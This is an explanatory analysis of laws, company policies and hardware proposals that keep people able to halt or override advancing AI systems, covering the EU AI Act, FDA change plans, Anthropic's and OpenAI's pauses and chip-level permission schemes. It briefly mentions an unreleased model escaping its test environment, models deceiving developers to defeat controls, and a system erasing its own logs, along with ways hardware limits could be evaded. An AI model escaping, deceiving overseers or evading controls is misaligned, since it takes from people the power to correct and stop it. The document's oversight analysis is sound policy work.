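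People who insist on a governor would reply that the stakes depend on what the system can access, and that an improving system may gain access to more. A keyboard app that can only update a word list will stay low-stakes, but one that can rewrite its own code and use the network might not, and its developer would find out only if somebody was watching. Those who want a governor would also object to reducing review so much that the people with the power to intervene no longer know when to use it. Keeping that power usable requires some routine review, but nobody has measured how much is enough for a system that keeps changing.

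## Laws that require someone able to intervene

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws on both positions. It requires companies to give people the power to intervene in AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but the form of that power depends on the context. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or helping to run an electricity supply. Others are part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it.

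### What Article 14 requires

The rule on human oversight is Article 14, and the current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Whoever has that job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
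- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The first three abilities amount to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. The last two make these people governors in the sense used here. The words "in a safe state" matter because stopping a system can itself do harm, for example if a surgical robot freezes with a blade in the patient.

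Article 14 generally requires a standing power to override the system but not routine review, since nothing in this list obliges anyone to approve each decision. Systems that identify people remotely, for instance from camera footage, are an exception. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

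Under the third paragraph, the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For a tool that ranks job applicants, it may be enough that a recruiter can ignore the ranking and switch the tool off. Software that balances an electricity grid may need alarms, trained operators on every shift and a manual mode.

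The list of abilities applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", but the first paragraph, which requires effective oversight, has no such qualification. A provider might argue from the list that a tool whose output nobody uses for weeks needs no stop button. The most natural reading is that context determines how someone can intervene, but cannot justify having nobody able to do so. No court has yet tested that reading.

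Article 14 covers a system's design, and other articles assign duties to the companies that provide or deploy it. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that this use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The Act thus requires that some people have the power to stop a system and that companies use that power in certain circumstances. But none of these articles specifies how many of the system's mistakes the overseers must be able to catch.

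### When the duty begins, and what it leaves out

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed it. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those that belong to regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

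Systems already on the market when the duty starts are also exempt. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the tool's design after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Whether an improving system keeps the exemption depends largely on what counts as a change in design. A new architecture presumably counts, but neither the amended article nor its explanatory recital specifies whether retraining alone does. The exemption gives a provider a reason to describe its updates as minor or to put off a redesign that would make the product safer.

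The amendments also let the Commission limit how Article 14 applies to some products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. Machinery moves to a separate regime, for which the Commission must write equivalent requirements that apply by August 2028. In principle neither change lowers protection, but a manufacturer may have to look outside Article 14 for the oversight its product needs.

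Official guidance has so far dealt mainly with other questions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. The draft does specify, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, that involving a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class, so a company cannot avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. The guidelines that the Commission published on 12 November 2026, discussed in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), cover telling people when they are dealing with AI. Providers therefore still have little official help in deciding which measures are "commensurate".

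The larger gap concerns systems that are not high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic later added a second AI agent as "CEO", and results improved in its own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same arrangement lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a shop is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not require anyone to be able to stop such an agent. The Act is consistent with the view that the need for a governor depends on the stakes, but it defines the stakes by the intended use, not by everything the agent could do.

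### Systems that change after approval

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A change in the system's intended purpose also requires a new assessment.

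A change to a system that keeps learning is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, described it in the technical documents and included it in the first assessment. Suppose a provider documents that its hiring tool will retrain every month on new applications. The retrained versions need no new assessment as long as they stay within the documented limits. If the provider starts using the tool to choose whom to dismiss, the exemption does not cover that change of purpose.

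The protection this gives depends on how the provider writes the limits. If they cap only the accuracy lost in each update, small losses can build up, just as a drift alarm misses gradual change when it compares each version only with the one before. A minimum accuracy for every version would limit the total loss. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify a figure or which kind of limit to use.

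Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to remove the risk of biased outputs shaping later inputs, or to reduce it as far as possible. Such a feedback loop arises if recruiters mostly hire the people the tool ranks highest and the tool then learns from who was hired, which makes its past rankings seem correct. The experiments that trained models on their own majority answers show why this rule is needed.

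These rules work like an update gate, but the provider often operates it. Under Article 43, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an independent body, for most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit. The provider of the hiring tool decides whether an update is substantial and, if so, whether the new version passes. Sawaf would call this reflexive. Authorities can investigate later, but by then the update may have been in use for months.

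The gate also covers only changes to the system itself. The agent that remembered permissions became unsafe because the service around it changed, which Article 43 would not cover. Providers must monitor their systems after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this monitoring. The rules also do not expressly require a provider to keep an earlier version that it could restore, so a deployer may be able to stop a system but have no safe version to return to.

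Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's whole approach is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. A provider can describe a monthly retraining schedule in advance, but not edits that an agent hasn't yet devised. If a high-risk agent rewrites its own code, its provider must keep it within limits set beforehand or stop for a new assessment whenever a rewrite may affect compliance. This is a legal duty on the provider, and it doesn't technically prevent the software from running.

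### The American plan for medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and changes covered by the plan then need no further permission. The agency expects a plan to include a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

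An early device with such a plan was Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law explicitly provided for these plans. A 2019 FDA discussion paper had already illustrated the limits of such a plan with an imaginary intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided it still detects real emergencies as well as before.

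| Proposed new version | New FDA review? |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms, with real emergencies detected as well as before | No, if it passes the tests in the plan |
| Fewer false alarms, but more real emergencies missed | The plan does not permit this version |
| Predicts instability 15 minutes before it starts | Yes, because the device now makes a new claim |

The third version might be the most useful. It needs a new review because the FDA assessed an alarm for patients who are already unstable, and the evidence for that alarm does not show that doctors can rely on a prediction.

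The FDA's approach differs from the EU's treatment of hiring tools in who sets the limits. The FDA must approve the plan, so a maker cannot give itself broad permission. The agency can also require the maker to report when the device does not function as intended under the plan. But the maker still runs the tests, and a plan can cover updates that software makes automatically. A person outside the company therefore approves the rules for updates without approving each update. The theorems and experiments on update gates support much the same arrangement, provided neither the maker nor the system can loosen the tests afterwards.

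### A right to have a person look again

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

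Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan. Under Article 22, the applicant may be able to require the bank to have an employee review the decision. The employee must be able to override that one refusal, but doesn't need the power to stop the software from refusing the next thousand applicants or to reverse an update that made it stricter. The right also helps only people who suspect something is wrong and ask for a review.

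Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to escape it by having someone sign off on whatever the machine recommends. European data protection authorities say the person's involvement must be meaningful, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In that case, having a bank employee at the end of the process is not enough to take the score outside Article 22.

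Some laws go further and require a person to approve each result. A 2025 Illinois law on AI in psychotherapy bars licensed therapists from letting AI generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations unless the therapist reviews and approves them. The law requires routine review in a narrow field where one professional already takes responsibility for each patient. Such a requirement would be much harder to apply to an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

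### What company directors must know

*The Ungovernable Machine*, a March 2026 post from Stanford Law School, argues that the directors of many American companies already have a duty to oversee self-improving systems. The argument applies to a system that makes lasting changes to how it improves, gets better at making those changes with each round, and operates with limited human approval. The duty isn't limited to AI developers, and could apply to a logistics firm whose routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight.

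The duty comes from the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware court held that directors can be liable for failing to set up a system that would bring serious risks to their attention. Under later decisions, directors can be liable if they make no real attempt to create a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In either case, the person suing has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were failing in their duty and were not just careless.

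Two lawsuits against directors for failing to monitor risks had different outcomes. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a claim proceed against directors of an ice-cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most critical risk. The Stanford post argues that the controllability of a self-improving system could be just as critical for a company that depends on it. But the courts dismissed a shareholder suit against the directors of the software company SolarWinds over a major cyberattack, because the shareholders had not presented specific facts that showed bad faith. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks.

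The post responds to this problem by arguing that good monitoring is expensive, so a company that goes without it has made a deliberate economic choice, which makes bad faith easier to argue. This is the weakest step, because courts usually protect a deliberate decision to save money as business judgement. The case would be stronger if engineers had told the board that the system had begun erasing its own logs, and the board had let it continue without asking for further reports. The post says that a claim needs evidence of this kind. It also acknowledges that no court has applied the doctrine to self-improvement and that nobody has yet brought such a case.

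Even if a court accepted the argument, directors would mainly have to make a good-faith effort to learn about the risk. The post recommends human approval of sensitive changes, isolated test environments and logs that nobody can alter, but a board could reasonably choose other controls. The doctrine requires directors to monitor the system, but not to have a way to intervene in it. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to outsiders the system has harmed.

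### Laws for the most capable models

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to put a full shutdown capability in place before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It would have made a standing override power compulsory based on a model's scale and cost, regardless of its use, which is close to what defenders of a universal governor want for advanced AI.

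The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School points out that these include the risk of a model getting around its developer's oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. That last duty matters for systems that improve because a model may be working on its successor long before the public can use either. But a developer could comply by describing its controls accurately, and SB 53 does not require those controls to include a power to halt the model.

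New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, moved in the same direction. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the state adopted an approach closer to California's, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Developers can't obey a ban on release unless somebody can block the release, so the earlier version would have indirectly required that power. The reporting duty requires only that somebody notice an incident and tell the state.

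The EU sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models must notify it of them and must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, those large enough to affect society widely. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties to test these models against deliberate attack, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber threats. The duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have longer to comply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Unlike Article 14, they do not mention a stop button or a person able to override the model.

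A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law, comes closer to requiring someone able to intervene. Its signatories agree not to proceed with a model while its systemic risks are unacceptable, and to restrict, withdraw or recall it if necessary. They can keep that promise only if somebody in the company has the power to stop a release. But the company decides which risks are acceptable, subject to the Commission's supervision.

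According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires companies to assign four responsibilities for these risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. The people involved must get enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. These requirements would help a governor judge when to intervene, but they do not by themselves settle whether the person who monitors a risk can halt the model or can only warn someone who may ignore it.

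The AI Act gives one outside body, the European Commission, the power to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a provider that refuses. This makes the Commission closer to a governor than the UK's AI Security Institute is. But the power is designed for models on the market, and a recall might not stop a developer from using the same model internally to build the next one.

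## Whether developers can be held to the requirement

The European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but in most places the power to stop an advanced model belongs to the company that built it. That company has customers, investors and rivals, so it may prefer not to stop the model. Until recently, outsiders could hold the company to little except its own promises.

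### A promise the company can rewrite

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

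Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument depends on how the other companies respond. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is

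1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

If one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to about 3.9%. The benefit disappears if the pause makes the others more dangerous, for example if customers move to a careless rival and its risk rises from 1% to 2%. The policy includes no estimate of the size of this effect.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

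Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, so the first commitment now depends mainly on what its competitors are about to build. Anthropic itself judges what they are about to build, and any real doubt about a rival's progress releases it from the commitment.

The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether work goes ahead. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must also approve. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. So the people who can order a stop can also lift it or change the rule that required it.

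A breach carries no set penalty. Staff can report one anonymously, the company investigates, and the board hears of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures. The main consequence of a breach is lost trust. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the February change as a broken commitment, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

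### Pauses that companies chose

Both leading companies later paused some of their work anyway. In August, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. After another incident in September, it paused training of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI has since said that the September pause hurt its competitive position.

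Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safeguards were not ready by then. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But smaller research projects continued, which makes up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

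In each case the company's own leaders ordered the pause and could lift it. Neither company would have faced a fine for resuming early. The pauses do show that these companies can halt large training projects, and that competition does not always prevent it. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if a pause threatened its survival.

Anthropic also adopted a rule aimed at systems that improve. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If each new model takes T days to build with the help of the last one, and work on it starts only after a wait of w days, the wait reduces the number of generations per year by the fraction w / (T + w).

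| Time to build the next model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% fewer generations | 25% fewer | 33% fewer |
| 60 days | 19% fewer | 50% fewer | 60% fewer |
| 14 days | 50% fewer | 81% fewer | 87% fewer |

A 14-day wait therefore has little effect while models take months to build, but it would matter a great deal if self-improvement became very fast, because it would limit developers to 26 generations a year even if building were instant. The table overstates the slowdown, because people and older models can keep working during the wait. The wait gives evaluators time to find faults but doesn't require anyone to act on them.

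### Evaluators without a veto

In September Amodei called for companies to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes the terms for METR, the nonprofit that assessed the pace of Anthropic's research. Six METR staff get access similar to the company's own risk-assessment team, except to user data, legal material and details of model architecture. Evaluators may not hold shares in the developer or take its funding. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot block publication but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance.

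These evaluators have much better information than an ordinary auditor but no power to halt a model. If they found that someone had switched off an update gate, they could warn managers at once and the public later, but the managers would decide whether to halt the model. An evaluator would be a governor if they held the only signing key for new versions.

Evaluators are limited in both what they can publish and what they can access. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's first assessment, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the companies have not delivered full employee-like access, because protecting their intellectual property makes it expensive and inconvenient. No federal law requires either company to keep its evaluators, so a company that shut them out would mainly lose credibility.

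### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from gaining unintended access to other systems;
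- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The committee comes closest to being a governor. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes it as enforcing repairs, whereas Crowell & Moring mention only that it oversees the teams and auditors. Either way, its members are company directors, and the board could lift any stop they imposed. A committee that meets every few months would also be too slow to halt a model in an emergency, unless it gave someone that authority in advance.

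The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and it suggests only that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. But on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, which will at least let outsiders see who is late. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by 31 January as well.

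The federal government also relies on developers' consent for access to frontier models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a June executive order that sets up a voluntary framework for this access. Officials might find a serious fault this way, but the framework itself would not let them block the release.

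### When breaking a promise has a price

Existing law can hold developers to some promises after the fact. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel testimony from executives and documents from companies. If a company advertised a working off switch that it did not have, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even though no law required the switch. A company can reduce this risk by promising less. Anthropic, for instance, calls the targets in its safety roadmap public goals and "not hard commitments".

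At the end of October, the FTC investigation was still at an early stage, and a federal task force was considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. An investigation or lawsuit does not by itself stop a running model, although a court can sometimes order a company to stop an activity.

The European Commission has more direct powers. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early December those powers were only four months old, so companies had no record from which to judge how readily the Commission would use them.

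Even the largest fine could fail Hurwicz's test, because a company might still profit from breaking the rule. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of $50 billion, so the largest fine is $1.5 billion, and it expects a 50% chance of having to pay. The expected fine is $750 million. If withdrawing a model would cost the company $200 million a week, it would save money by refusing any withdrawal that lasted four weeks or more. Repeated fines, an enforceable ban on sales or personal penalties for managers would change that calculation.

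In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now argues for legislation that would set federal rules on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the speed of self-improvement and the overall pace of progress. According to UA.News, a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. This would put the decision to lift a stop outside the company. A ban on release would not cover every use of a model inside the company, but Amodei also wants a risk assessment before each new training run and before internal use.

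The critic thezvi supports such rules but doubts that they would have enough force, because a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements while revealing little. He notes that Anthropic already keeps a compliance document for California's SB 53 separate from its own policy. His objection applies mostly to reporting rules, since a developer can't satisfy a ban on release with a well-written document.

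People who want legislation also disagree about liability. Amodei would keep the existing approach, in which a company pays for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict liability for AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. The company would pay for harm however careful it had been, and executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. Systems that are weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable would fall under the reasonable-care rule.

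A missing off switch could be evidence of carelessness under the ordinary negligence rule. Strict liability would give a developer a financial reason to install a working switch, because the developer would have to pay for the harm whether or not a court found it careless. Both rules deter less when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If an accident does $1 trillion of damage and the company is worth $100 billion, its owners can lose at most a tenth of the damage. They may then accept a risk they would reject if they had to cover all the damage.

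### Rivals who do not stop

A rule that binds one company gives its rivals an advantage. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff in September, but that agreement with rivals may be difficult. An agreement could also be illegal, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to do. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would largely avoid this problem.

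OpenAI wants shared standards for a similar reason. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend largely on whether people could still monitor the models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explains that OpenAI's preferred metric is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction.

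This measure would miss improvements in an agent's memory or tools, which don't change the model's perplexity, so the other evaluations would have to test the whole agent.

Competition between countries is harder to solve, since no legislature can bind them all. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. He favours coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. On this view, how cautious a country can be depends on its lead. Amodei believes the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks it is larger than Amodei does.

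### Moving away and giving the model away

A developer that dislikes one country's rules may move to another, and a law based on where a company is headquartered then stops applying to it. The AI Act instead applies to models sold in the EU, wherever their developers are based. But a developer that trains a model outside the EU and uses it only to build the next one has no product on the European market to withdraw.

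Aguirre's plan would reach further. The US government would first ask companies to stop the largest training runs if the companies are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. A company can move its office more easily than it can replace its chips, but many of the most advanced chips are designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, so the wording would have to cover design as well. Aguirre would follow the American measures with an agreement among all countries that can manufacture advanced chips.

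Openly released models pose a different problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and retrain it to remove its safeguards. If the developer later discovers a dangerous fault, it can withdraw its own version but cannot halt the copies or roll them back. Each copy has a governor only if the person running it chooses to act as one. A regulator could still penalize these users, but would first have to find them.

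How much this weakens control over closed models depends on how far open models lag behind them. If open models match the best closed ones after six months, a rule that keeps a dangerous ability behind one company's safeguards delays its spread by about six months, unless the rule also covers open releases. That may be enough time to repair vulnerable software or prepare a defence. An override of an open model is effective only before publication, so the power to block a release is more valuable than the power to recall one.

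### Permission built into the hardware

Large-scale computing is easier to locate than a copied file, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Aguirre therefore proposes building the requirement into the chips. A large, tightly connected cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive requests for further computation and data on the cluster's activity. Without permission, the computation would stop. Because the hardware would enforce the requirement, a developer could not comply only on paper. The law would oblige manufacturers to build it in.

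The Insider reported that OpenAI's Control Room already uses permission in this way internally and blocks the company's models if the permission service fails. But OpenAI controls both the service and the computers, while Aguirre's version would have to work on machines whose owners might want to defeat it.

In his example, the permission requirement applies to clusters capable of 10^18 operations per second, roughly a thousand of today's high-end chips. He would also ban training runs above 10^27 operations in total. A cluster right at the permission threshold would need

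10^27 / 10^18 = 10^9 seconds

or about 32 years, to reach that total. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 116 such clusters. The threshold would therefore catch any single cluster that could break the training limit in a reasonable time. An evader would have to spread the work over many smaller clusters, which is harder because their chips exchange data more slowly. How much harder it would remain as distributed training improves is uncertain.

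Engineers would also have to show that owners with physical access could not disable the mechanism or send false data. Aguirre says that updates to existing equipment could meet many of the requirements, but that lasting solutions need new generations of chips. Older chips without the mechanism could stay in use for years. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so the agency would have to keep lowering the limit. If the necessary computation halved every year, a system that takes 10^27 operations today would take an eighth of that in three years.

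The mechanism would also control only the amount of computation, so it would treat good and bad updates of the same size the same way. A published model can run on far fewer than a thousand chips, and an agent can rewrite its tools or save a harmful habit in its memory with very little computation, so neither would need permission. Aguirre's plan includes other rules for some of these cases. Systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would need a kill switch that nobody can remove, while systems weak in all three would face no special requirements. His universal limits apply at the top of the scale, and below that the rules depend on the system.

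Whoever grants permission would hold great power. A government could shut down the data centres of a rival country or of a company that had criticised it. A thief who stole the keys could do the same, and a technical failure could stop hospitals and banks whose software shared a large cluster. Aguirre proposes that an international agency eventually set the limits, which would make it harder for one government to misuse them but would still leave a single body in charge.

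Dividing the permission among several offices would reduce this danger. Suppose three offices are each independently unavailable 1% of the time. If all three must approve, outages block a cluster about 3% of the time, and any one office can shut it down at will. If two approvals are enough, outages block it only about 0.03% of the time, and no office can shut it down alone. But two corrupt or hacked offices could then approve a forbidden training run over the third's objection.
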